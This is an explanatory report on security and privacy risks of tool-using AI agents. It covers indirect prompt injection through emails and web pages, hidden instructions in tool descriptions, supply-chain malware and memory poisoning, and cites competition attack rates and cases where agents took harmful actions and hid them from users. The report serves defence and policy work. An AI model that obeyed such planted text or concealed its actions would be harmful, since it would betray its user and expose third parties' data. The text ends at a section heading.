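# Security and privacy risks of AI assistants and agents, and whether to address them before release or after harm

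## What AI agents can reach and when safeguards can be applied

An AI assistant is a product that uses a large language model to answer and help one user. A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. Many assistants can now read their user's mail, files and calendar. An AI agent uses tools to pursue a goal over several steps, with limited human supervision. A tool is a function the model can call to read or affect something outside itself, for example to search a mailbox, send an email or run code.

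The access that makes AI assistants and agents useful also makes them risky. An outsider may exploit it to harm the user, and a product may leak data or exceed its permissions without being attacked. Governments and firms can address these risks before a product reaches users, through duties on the developer, or after something goes wrong, through repair, reporting, compensation and penalties. The right balance between the two depends partly on what an agent can access and which of its mistakes can still be undone.

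### The loop an agent runs

*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding", the software that equips the model with tools. The model produces only text, and the scaffolding turns some of that text into actions.

Take a personal agent with access to its user's mail, calendar, files and payment card. The user, call her Ruth, types a single request: sort my inbox and book my trip to the conference in Lisbon. Then roughly this happens:

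1. The scaffolding places Ruth's request in the context window, which is the text the model sees at once. The window already holds the developer's standing instructions and a description of each tool.
2. The model writes a tool call, say a mailbox search for "Lisbon".
3. The scaffolding runs the search and adds the result, the text of eleven emails, to the window.
4. The model processes the longer window and writes the next call, perhaps a calendar check, then a flight search, then a payment. The loop repeats until the model writes a final answer to Ruth or the scaffolding stops it, for instance to ask for her approval.

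Ruth's request, the developer's instructions and an email from a stranger all enter the same context window. The scaffolding can label who wrote what, but the labels are also input, and the model has only learned to give them weight. This makes indirect prompt injection possible, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in an email or web page as if its user had given them. The agent's loop also makes testing harder, because each step depends on the result of the last one. The sequence of steps is not set in advance and may differ from one inbox to another.

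Many agents also keep a memory, notes that the scaffolding stores and feeds back into later sessions. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, contrasts such systems with a stateless model, which takes one input and returns one output, so that a filter on each "covers it". This overstates the protection filters give, since clever users get past them in ordinary chatbots too. But memory adds a further risk, because text that enters it today can affect what the agent does weeks later in an unrelated task. Chu also points out that a combination of steps can cause harm even when each step was within the agent's authority. For example, Ruth's agent has permission to open her passport scan and to email hotels, which is all it needs to send the scan to the wrong hotel.

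### From answering to acting

DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper by the four British regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications, distinguishes agents by their "plan–act loop". Many assistants fetch live information, but an agent uses it to carry a task through several steps. The paper sets out five levels of autonomy. A system at the lowest level only reacts to the request in front of it. An "assistant" can plan a few steps and use approved tools, but leaves the execution to the user. An "operator" completes a bounded job, such as filing an expense claim, once the user has authorised it; Ruth's agent is at this level. A "collaborator" starts work unprompted but needs approval for high-impact decisions, and the highest level is an "autonomous actor". In March 2026 the regulators placed most practical deployments at the assistant or operator level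 and described the top two levels as still largely theoretical.

The same product can operate at two of these levels on the same day. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its action space. Autonomy depends on how the agent is configured. Some coding agents, for example, have a mode that skips requests for permission. The action space is the set of things the agent can do, which is determined by its tools. If Ruth turns off payment approval, her agent goes from proposing a flight to buying one, even though its model and tools are the same.

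Stein sorts tools into those that perceive (read data), those that reason (analyse it) and those that act (change something outside). Tools of each kind can be narrow, reaching a single service such as one airline's booking system, or general, reaching almost anything, as a web browser does. Ruth never listed a browser among the things her agent could use, but it will probably need one to book the trip.

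| | What the agent can read | What it can change | What it can send out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Messages and attachments, including other people's confidences and password-reset links | Folders, filters, deletions | Replies, forwards, new messages |
| Calendar | Appointments, places, names of those attending | Times, entries, cancellations | Invitations, with whatever text they contain |
| Files | Passport scan, tax returns, contracts | Edits, renamed or deleted documents | Attachments and sharing links |
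| Payment card | Card details, past purchases | Ruth's balance, through purchases and refunds | Money, and her details to each merchant |
| Web browser | Any page it opens | Settings and orders on sites where Ruth has logged in | Anything it types into a form or a web address |

The rows overlap, so working out what an agent can reach means looking at its tools together. Access to a mailbox that receives password-reset links also opens a way into most of Ruth's other accounts. Removing one tool may not cut off the data behind it. Stein's example is ChatGPT, which can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser with the user's login, or a code tool that holds the right access token.

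Much of what the agent reads also belongs to people who never chose to use it. Ruth's friends and clients wrote to her, and she gave the agent access to their messages.

### What can go wrong

Security engineers sort failures by which of three properties they damage.

Confidentiality means that only people with a right to information can see it. Ruth's agent breaches it by emailing her passport scan to the wrong hotel. The British regulators give a similar example of an agent that manages an inbox and could share credentials or confidential emails by mistake.

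Integrity means that data and actions stay correct, and that only those with authority change them. If the agent misreads the conference programme, moves a client meeting to fit and books the flight for the wrong week, Ruth's calendar and card statement now contain entries she did not want, even though no secret has leaked.

Availability means that people can get at their data and services when they need them. An agent causes a small failure of availability if it moves the airline's check-in notice to a folder Ruth never opens, and a large one if it deletes her files.

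None of these examples involves an attacker, though each could. Someone might have planted the wrong hotel address in an email so that the passport scan would be sent to them. Security, in the narrow sense, means defending against such a person, while privacy concerns whether personal data flows where it should not, whatever the cause. The two overlap, but an agent can fail at one without failing at the other. A fraudster who tricks the agent into buying a worthless ticket has defeated its security but may have learned nothing private. If the agent explains Ruth's late arrival to the conference organisers by mentioning her hospital appointment, it has compromised her privacy even though no attacker was involved.

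Official usage, such as NIST's, is broader. NIST lists three sources of security risk: attacks through the data a model learns from or works on, models with deliberately planted backdoors, and models that nobody has compromised but whose behaviour still threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability. Under this broader usage, the hospital email is also a security matter. The narrower usage is practical because it separates problems that need different remedies. Hardening an agent against hostile emails does not stop it from oversharing in ordinary use.

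### When safeguards can be applied

A product like Ruth's agent passes through design, training, testing, release, operation, incident and repair. During design, the provider (the firm that builds the system) decides whether the agent gets a payment tool, how much it may spend and which actions need Ruth's approval. Training affects how the model responds when an email contains a strange instruction. During testing, staff or outside experts attack the product and also run it on ordinary errands, ideally with dummy mailboxes and no real money. Release makes the product available to users outside those tests. In operation, logs and monitoring can show what it does with real mail. An incident is a failure that affects somebody, and repair is the work that follows, such as withdrawing a tool, cancelling exposed passwords, retraining the model, refunding a purchase or telling people their data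 has leaked.

Rules that apply before release, which lawyers call *ex ante* regulation, cover design, training, testing and the decision to release. Responses after harm, or *ex post* measures, begin with the incident. Operation overlaps with both. A provider has to build in logging before launch, but investigators need the logs only after something goes wrong. Deployers, the organisations that put the system to use, also revisit some design decisions after release when they choose which mailboxes to connect and which approvals to require.

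How much a late safeguard can undo depends on the failure. An airline may refund the wrong flight, and a backup may restore a deleted folder, but once a passport scan has reached a stranger, nobody can be sure of getting every copy back. Confidentiality therefore depends more on early safeguards than integrity and availability do, although a payment to a fraudster or a deletion without a backup can be just as irreversible.

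In early 2026, the US government was still asking how well these safeguards work for agents. In its January request, NIST asked developers and researchers how to anticipate threats during development, how to detect incidents after deployment, and how patching an agent differs from patching ordinary software. It also asked how far anyone had got with "undoes, rollbacks, or negations" of unwanted actions. Agencies do not usually ask the public questions they can already answer well, so NIST probably lacked good answers about safeguards both before and after release.

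The stages also repeat, because each time a provider replaces the underlying model, adds tools or changes default settings, it releases something new to users. The fix for an incident is usually an update too, so it needs its own testing before release, and a hurried fix can break something else. Since many agents run on the same few models, Stein warns that one bad update could make a large number of them fail together.

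An agent's reach can grow without any action by its provider. Most large developers support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents, and anyone can publish a tool that uses it. Stein traces an unofficial connector for Google Calendar to 5 December 2024. Anthropic added a calendar tool to its Claude assistant in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT that August. For some months before either company did so, people could already give an agent access to their calendars through a stranger's code. A rule that applies "before release" therefore has to specify which product and which developer it covers.

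### How widely people use agents

Good figures exist for the use of assistants. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of US adults in a May 2026 poll had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports lower use in a February survey, with about half of adults using chatbots at all and 24% using them daily. Three months of growth probably cannot explain a gap that size. The polls also used different terms, "large language model" and "chatbot", and together they support no estimate more precise than between half and two thirds of adults.

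The evidence on agents is thinner. The best official figure comes from a survey of 30,698 people that the British science and technology ministry ran from November 2025 to March 2026 (DSIT, 2026). In it, 19% of UK adults said they had used an AI system at work in the previous three months that decides and acts on its own, for instance by starting a new task. The figure for AI that generates text or speech was 56%. Respondents judged for themselves what counted as acting on its own, so the 19% may include some fairly passive software. It also leaves out agents used at home. In the same survey, 69% of adults named privacy and security among the risks of AI.

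Workplace surveys don't separate agents that use tools from other kinds of AI. In Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), a July survey of 1,106 employed adults, 20% said that AI now handles all or nearly all of at least one task they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. A chatbot that drafts a report without using any tools would count. The US Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI of any kind in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. The share rises to 32% when firms are weighted by employment, because large firms use AI more.

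Stein uses a catalogue of 177,436 public MCP tools, with download counts for about a quarter of them. Tools that take actions rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. However, a download records an installation and does not show that an agent ever called the tool. Software-related tools also account for 90% of the downloads, so the trend mostly describes programmers and their coding agents. None of these sources includes a count of the people who, like Ruth, give a consumer agent such as Meta's Muse access to their mailbox and payment card.

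## How hostile text takes control of an agent

Anyone who knows Ruth's email address can put text into her agent's context window without a password, because the agent is set up to read her incoming mail. An indirect prompt injection requires no other access.

Prompt injection is older than today's agents. Simon Willison, a software developer, named it in September 2022, when the hostile text usually came from the person typing to the model. In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material that an application later retrieves. They demonstrated data theft and other attacks.

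### One email in Ruth's inbox

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a scenario that closely fits Ruth's inbox. Someone who would profit if she missed a contract deadline could send her what looks like a marketing newsletter, with a few sentences written for her agent. These may be in plain view below the special offers, or in white text on a white background, which Ruth cannot see but the scaffolding passes on like any other text. The sentences have no effect while the newsletter is unread.

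Then Ruth asks her agent whether anything urgent has come in. The model writes a mail search, the scaffolding returns the unread messages, and the newsletter enters the context window along with the message about the contract. If the attack works, the model's next tool call marks the contract message as read. The scaffolding runs the call because Ruth allowed the agent to manage her mail. The model then answers with a list of messages that leaves out the one about the contract.

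Ruth has no reason to suspect anything. Many products log tool calls, and the log would show the change, but checking it would take up time she delegated the job to save. Dziemian and colleagues call this property of an attack concealment. Concealment also puts other users at risk. A user who spots a strange payment can cancel the card and complain to the provider, which can then look for the cause. If nobody notices, the attacker can send the same newsletter to thousands of other inboxes, and safeguards that rely on an incident report don't take effect.

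Ruth asked a question, but Gavish (2026) warns in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that an attack may need no input from the user. An agent that sorts mail as it arrives would process the newsletter without Ruth asking anything.

### Why the model cannot tell whose words to follow

Programmers faced a version of this problem long before language models. A badly written website inserts customers' text directly into its database commands, so a customer who types a command instead of a name can take over the database. The standard fix is to send the command and the name separately, so the database treats the name as a name whatever it contains. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, describes agent hijacking as the latest form of this weakness.

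The old repair does not work for language models, because they receive all their input through one channel. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers on attacks and defences, attributes the vulnerability to the lack of a barrier between inputs that deserve different levels of trust. The separators that developers put between the user's request and an email are ordinary text, so an attacker can imitate them. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, fake separators were among the techniques that worked best on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The technique with the highest success rate overall was text that mimics the model's step-by-step reasoning.

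Training a model to give the user's words more weight makes attacks harder, but it is less reliable than a rule that ordinary code enforces on every input. Attackers deliberately write messages unlike those the model saw in training, and the training may fail on them.

An agent also can't ignore every instruction it reads in an email. The conference organisers ask speakers to upload their slides by Friday, the hotel asks guests to confirm an arrival time, and Ruth wants her agent to deal with both. Wang and colleagues call such jobs context-dependent tasks. They found that most tests of defences leave them out, which makes any defence that works by ignoring what the agent reads look better than it is. The model has to decide whether Ruth would want a particular sender to influence a particular matter, and it can't tell that from the grammar of the message.

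The planted text does not need to contain an instruction. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, gives the example of an agent that settles a dispute over damaged goods. The platform's order record authorises a refund of $899.99. The buyer submits evidence that mentions an invented policy adding a repair allowance, or that gives the authorised total as $1,074.99, and the agent pays the larger sum. In Ruth's case, a stranger could send an email stating that the hotel now collects passport scans at a new address.

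Zhang and colleagues count content as an injection attack when it tries to influence a decision that its source has no right to determine. They call it misinformation when a buyer lies about something the buyer is the proper source for, such as the reason for wanting a refund. Across 90 cases and five models, injection attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time without a defence. False statements about the rules, the available options or the current facts worked better on average than openly stating what the attacker wanted. This definition is broader than the usual one and overlaps with ordinary fraud, which also fools people. But the results show that even a perfect detector of hidden commands would miss some of these attacks.

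### What an attacker needs to steal data

An attacker can make an agent misfile an email if the agent reads the attacker's message and has a tool that can change the mailbox. Data theft requires three conditions, which Willison called the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025: the agent has access to private data, it reads untrusted content (any text or image that someone other than its user or developer could have created), and it has a way to send data out.

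The theft fails if any one of the three is missing. An agent without private data has nothing worth taking. An agent that reads no untrusted content never receives the attacker's instructions. And if a hijacked agent can't send data out, it may collect Ruth's tax returns in its context window, but the attacker never gets them.

In practice each condition is hard to remove. A mailbox the agent can send from meets all three by itself, since it holds private messages, accepts text from strangers and can deliver text to them. Removing the agent's permission to send email may not be enough, because an agent that opens a web page passes the full address to whoever runs the site, and the address can contain a password or a line from a contract. The three conditions also apply only to data theft. An attacker who wants to delete Ruth's files, or charge her card for a worthless ticket, does not need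 the agent to send any secrets.

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, met all three conditions in a product that large companies were already using. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security firm Aim Security, disclosed it in June 2025 under the name EchoLeak, and Microsoft listed it as CVE-2025-32711. In the attack, an attacker sends an employee an email worded as if for a human reader, which gets it past Microsoft's injection filter. When the employee later asks Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. The planted text then leads Copilot to write an answer containing an image link, with confidential data in the link's address. The employee's browser fetches the image automatically, which sends the data to the attacker. The employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything.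 Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers before the disclosure and said that no customers had been affected, so EchoLeak is evidence of a serious vulnerability in a released product rather than of an actual theft.

Willison considers a filter that catches 99% of attacks effectively worthless. That rate is fine for ordinary errors, which arrive more or less at random, but attackers search for the 1% that the filter misses and need only one theft to succeed.

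### The 2026 competition

Dziemian and colleagues describe the competition that produced the most detailed figures on how often such attacks work. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran the three-week competition, which had a $40,000 prize fund, in collaboration with the British and American government AI institutes and several leading developers. The 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. Eighteen scenarios involved an agent with tools for jobs such as shopping, banking or home automation, fifteen involved a coding agent, and eight involved an agent that operates a screen with mouse and keyboard.

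Each scenario specified an innocent task, a place where the attacker could plant text, and a harmful action for the agent to take. In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks to succeed. A program checked that the agent had made the harmful tool call, and a language model then checked that the agent's final answer gave no hint of the injection or the harmful action. After Gray Swan removed duplicates, about 272,000 attempts remained, of which 8,648 (roughly 3.2%) had succeeded.

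Attacks succeeded against every model. The attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeeded, ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. The published rates exclude the other four scenarios, which were part of a trial round. Agents with tools, the kind most like Ruth's, were the easiest to attack, with a success rate of 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for agents that operate a screen and 2.5% for coding agents.

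All these figures are lower because they count only attacks that stayed hidden. About 16% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the harmful action, and about half of those also stayed hidden. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 24% of the attacks that produced the action stayed hidden, which implies that it took the harmful action in around 2% of attempts, four times its headline rate. Which figure matters depends on whether Ruth could still undo the harm if she noticed it.

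Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and found that more capable models were slightly more robust (correlation −0.31). With 13 models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Within Anthropic's family, the more capable models were more robust. A buyer would learn little about security from capability scores alone, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that attack tests like this one can help buyers compare models.

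Attacks also carried over between models, mostly from stronger models to weaker ones. The organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. Those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One template, which presented the agent's situation as a simulation with its own control panel, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models with only small changes. An attacker who gets past the best model can therefore expect the same attack to work on many weaker ones.

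The set-up made the attackers' work easier than it would be in real life. They saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which tool call they had to produce. Ruth's attacker would have to guess what she was going to ask and which tools her agent had. The organisers also had providers switch off the filters that some of these models normally run with, and most models ran without their step-by-step reasoning mode. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not study attackers who adapt to the agent's replies over a longer exchange.

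### What other tests found

A low attack success rate may reflect old attacks more than a strong model. In early 2025 CAISI published tests of an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, travel, chat and banking tasks. The strongest attack already in the set succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and testers at the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tried them on others they had held back, where the best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, chat and banking settings, which they weren't designed for. The 11% figure was accurate for known attacks, but a developer that reported only that figure would have badly understated the risk from a determined attacker. The model is long out of date, but testing newer models only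 against known attacks can mislead in the same way.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) tested agents on longer jobs. The agents typed commands into a computer's terminal and met planted text in file names, file contents, settings, archives and the output of other programs. The study combined 40 tasks with 56 attacks and recorded 41,824 attacked runs of 19 models, 26,220 of them without any defence. In the undefended runs, attacks succeeded on average 19.6% of the time according to a language-model judge, and 15.4% according to automatic checks for evidence such as a stolen file. Models openly refused in at most 1% of runs.

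The judged rates for individual models range from 3.2% to 41.9%. The lowest figure, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is misleading because that model's runs often stopped early when they hit a spending limit, and its rate was 11.4% under the automatic checks. The lowest judged rate without that problem is 8.4%, for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's small GPT-5-Nano.

GPT-5, a much more capable model than GPT-5-Nano, fell for 26.3% of the attacks. Nguyen and colleagues found that it often treated planted instructions as a necessary step in the user's job and carried them out along with the rest. It completed the user's own task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user would usually have received what they asked for, which would help hide a successful attack.

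Whether an attack succeeds depends on the agent's scaffolding as well as the model. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded in their own simple set-up and replayed them in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 22% succeeded again. Some of that drop is probably chance, since Dziemian and colleagues found that a successful attack does not always work a second time, even under identical conditions. But the drop is too large to assume that a success rate measured in one product applies to another.

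*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested a situation closer to Ruth's. In the spring of 2026, the researchers installed OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, on a real machine and connected it to working test accounts for Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram, and to a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. They tested attacks meant to extract a summary of the inbox, transfer money or switch off security settings, among other goals. Some attacks hid the harmful request as the last item on an ordinary to-do list, and others included a fake trail of approvals for it. Across 169 cases and five models, including GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, between 10.7% and 29.6% of the attacks succeeded.

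Messages from strangers in group chats account for many of the successful attacks. They succeeded in all 15 cases with every model. Attacks of all kinds succeeded 10.7% of the time against the most robust model, which is only about 18 successes, so it seems to have resisted nearly everything else. A likely reason the group messages succeeded is that the agent's software can pass them to the model in the place reserved for instructions. If so, the fault is in that software, and a better model would not fix it.

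These tests do not cover the newest models. Zhao and colleagues note that Anthropic reported its own injection tests in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. One of those tests is mostly private, partly to prevent developers from training their models to pass it, so outsiders cannot repeat the full measurement.

### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

An attack that succeeds only 0.5% of the time is still a risk, because sending more emails costs almost nothing. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

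| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (lowest in the competition) | 5% | 39% |
| 3.2% (all models together) | 28% | 96% |
| 8.5% (highest in the competition) | 59% | over 99.9% |

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be far off. In CAISI's tests on five harmful tasks, single attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the success rate rose only to 80%, whereas independent attempts at 57% would have made success practically certain.

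Much of the gap probably arises because the formula uses an average success rate, which gives too high an answer whenever the odds differ from case to case. Suppose an attack succeeds 0.5% of the time. If every agent has the same 0.5% chance of falling for it on each try, the chance of at least one success in a hundred tries is the 39% in the table. If the attack instead always works on one agent in 200 and never on the others, repeating it against the same agent achieves no more than the first try. Reality lies somewhere between these two cases. The odds did vary in the competition, where no attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 24 of the 37 scenarios.

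But the formula is too optimistic, because attackers learn. The 0.5% success rate includes every failed experiment, many of them by beginners, so it measures how hard it is to find an attack that works. At that rate, finding one takes 200 attempts on average. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, those against the Claude and GPT families worked again at least half the time. An attacker can search for a working attack on their own copy of the agent, where no victim will notice the failures, and send Ruth only one that worked. Her risk is then much higher than one in 200, though the attack may fail because her inbox differs from the attacker's test inbox, and a provider that spots it can block it for everyone.

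### Attacks outside the laboratory

Attackers have started to plant such text on the public web, although most of it is crude. In December 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake customer comments. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. Unit 42 believes this was the first reported case of an injection aimed at such a system, but knows of no confirmed success against one in actual use.

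The same team's survey, published in March 2026, lists pages written to make a visiting agent send $5,000 to the attacker's account, buy running shoes or delete a database. The largest group, 28.6%, were meant only to produce irrelevant output, such as the word "cabbage" five million times. More than a third of the planted texts were in plain view, and 85% used tricks that con artists use on people, such as false authority.

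In a broader search published in April 2026, Google looked for phrases typical of prompt injection in Common Crawl, an archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month. Its Gemini model classified the results, and people checked what remained. Many of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection. The genuine cases included pranks, attempts to win recommendations for a business, and a small number of attempts to steal data or destroy files. Google saw little sign of the advanced methods that researchers had already published.

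Google found 32% more malicious cases in the February 2026 archive than in the November 2025 one. It did not publish the number of pages behind that percentage, so the increase could be a handful or thousands. The archive also leaves out most social media. Neither survey covers private email, where Ruth is most exposed. Finding planted text on a web page also does not establish whether any agent obeyed it.

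Hostile texts found later look more professional. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that in April 2026 the security firm Forcepoint found texts on live sites aimed at financial fraud, data destruction and theft of access keys. Forcepoint's researcher adds that the damage grows with the agent's privileges, and that a browser assistant that can only summarise pages carries little risk. In July, Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reported on two campaigns documented by the security firm Zscaler. One posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers first pushed their pages up the search results so that agents would be more likely to find them, which few pranksters would bother to do.

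Researchers keep breaking released products. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four teams that broke agents in four different ways within ten days that July. Their targets included Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome. One of the attacks poisoned an agent's memory.

Confirmed victims are much harder to find than vulnerable products. Google thinks this is because agents used to be too unreliable to carry out an attacker's plan, and it expects attacks to grow as agents improve. Some attacks may also go unreported because the victims never notice them. Public reports are therefore not enough to determine how much harm these attacks have already done.

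Besides criminals, at least one company has tried the technique. In December 2026, The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* reported that the Chinese cloud company had been sending AI agents prompts designed to extract the agents' operating instructions, as well as data from their users' computers. Alibaba Cloud said the prompts were part of its measures against abuse and that it would stop sending them. Public exposure can pressure a company that has a reputation to protect, but it doesn't put the same pressure on the anonymous sender of a newsletter.

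## Attacks through add-ons, stored memory, credentials and other agents

The hostile newsletter affects Ruth's agent only while its text is in the context window. After the session ends, the attacker has to get the model to read another message. But an attacker who gains access to the agent's tools, memory or passwords can keep influencing it for weeks. If the agent also exchanges messages with other agents, the attack may reach people who never received the newsletter.

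### Add-ons that carry instructions or code

The usual way to add a tool to an agent is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024. An MCP server is a small program that connects an agent to a service such as a calendar. When Ruth adds the server, it sends the scaffolding a list of its tools, with a name, a description and an input format for each. The scaffolding puts the list in the context window so the model can choose from it.

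A malicious developer can hide instructions in a tool's description. Suppose Ruth connects her agent to a currency conversion server for a trip, and the tool's description states that it works only if the agent also supplies the text of her latest bank email. If the model complies, the developer receives the email along with the amount to convert, and Ruth sees a correct sum in euros. Chu warns that an agent cannot tell such a server from an honest one. Training a model to distrust descriptions is also difficult, because it has to follow them to use any tool properly. The hidden instruction enters the context window in every session until Ruth removes the server, even if she never converts any money.

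Some agents also accept skills, which are downloadable folders of instructions for a kind of task, often with scripts. Attackers need to disguise malicious instructions less in a skill than in a tool description, because users install skills for the agent to follow.

Add-ons also contain ordinary code, which can do harm even if the model resists hidden instructions. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* summarises a 2026 report by OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software risks. It describes postmark-mcp, the first malicious MCP server that researchers caught in the wild. Its developer published fifteen clean versions, in which a security check would have found nothing wrong, and then added one line that sent the attacker a blind copy of the user's outgoing email.

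### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

Attackers can also poison a component that the add-on's author did not write. LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets software call many companies' language models through one interface. Many agent frameworks depend on it, so people may run it without having heard of it. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM containing malware on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages.

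*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes how attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that its build system ran. The build system fetched Trivy without specifying a version and received one that attackers had already compromised. The scanner ran in the same environment as the long-lived passwords for publishing releases. The attackers stole those passwords and uploaded their own versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, without changing its public source code.

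According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the malware ran on installation, collected credentials and files, and sent them to a remote server. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malware's targets included cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys administrators use to log in to other machines. It adds that people could have received the package indirectly, through an agent framework or MCP server that depended on it. Help Net Security attributes the attack to a bot that needed no human direction after launch, but neither PyPI nor LiteLLM mentions such a bot.

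The infected versions were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, and PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads in that time. Willison (2026) passed on a lower count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, and LiteLLM put the exposure at about 40 minutes. PyPI runs the index, so its figures are probably the most reliable, and the lower count seems to cover only part of the exposure. Neither figure is a count of victims, since one company's automated systems can download the same package many times a day.

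Many systems installed the infected versions because they take the newest release automatically. PyPI estimates that between 40% and 50% of LiteLLM installations work this way. The analysis that Willison cited also found that 88% of 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM would have accepted an infected version. Waiting a few days before installing new releases would have avoided this attack, but it also delays fixes for known flaws unless the user makes an exception for them.

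PyPI received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. It came from FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had noticed processes multiplying inexplicably on a computer. Malware with fewer bugs might have stayed on PyPI longer. PyPI quarantined the package 1 hour and 12 minutes after the report. That stopped new downloads, but the stolen passwords kept working until their owners replaced them. LiteLLM told affected users to treat every credential on the machine as compromised.

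Similar attacks followed. In May, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the JavaScript equivalent of PyPI, and of two packages on PyPI, one of them from the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM was not affected that time, because it does not use Mistral's package.

### Memory that carries an attack into later sessions

An agent treats the notes in its memory as a record of what its user wants or what worked before, and an attacker needs to add only one false note.

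Suppose an attacker sends Ruth an email claiming that her employer now books all travel through a new agency, and giving an address for passport details. Her agent saves this as a fact about her. Three weeks later she asks it to book another trip, and it sends her passport scan to the attacker. The email is no longer in the context window, so a filter that looks for hostile messages finds nothing. In the log of the second session, the agent appears to be following Ruth's own preference.

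Dong and colleagues tested this kind of attack in a 2025 experiment known as MINJA. Their attacker could not edit the agent's memory and could only ask it questions, like any other user. The agents stored past questions, and the reasoning that answered them, in a memory shared by all users. When a new question came in, they retrieved similar records as examples.

One of the agents answered questions about hospital records. The attacker wanted it to fetch the wrong patient's data whenever another user asked about a particular patient. The attack ran roughly as follows:

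1. The attacker asks about patient A and adds a remark that A's data is now under patient B's number.
2. The agent includes this false step in its reasoning and saves the exchange.
3. The attacker asks similar questions with shorter and shorter versions of the remark. The agent retrieves its own earlier answers as examples and keeps repeating the false step.
4. Eventually the attacker drops the remark altogether. The agent saves an innocent-looking question with false reasoning attached, and is likely to retrieve it when an honest user asks about patient A.

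The attack planted malicious records 98.2% of the time, a figure that Chu also reports. The agent answered a smaller share of later questions as the attacker wanted, around three quarters on average. Both rates probably overstate the risk to Ruth. Her agent's memory is hers alone, so an attacker has to plant a note through an email or a web page and cannot watch how the agent responds. The agent is also less likely to use a false record if its memory already holds many correct ones about the same subject.

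A false note lasts until someone deletes it. Deleting it may not be enough, because an agent that summarises its old notes can copy the false one into the summary. The success rates in the 2026 competition came from single exchanges, so they do not measure this risk. Chu reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that follows an attack from one session into later ones.

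### Credentials that make the agent look like its user

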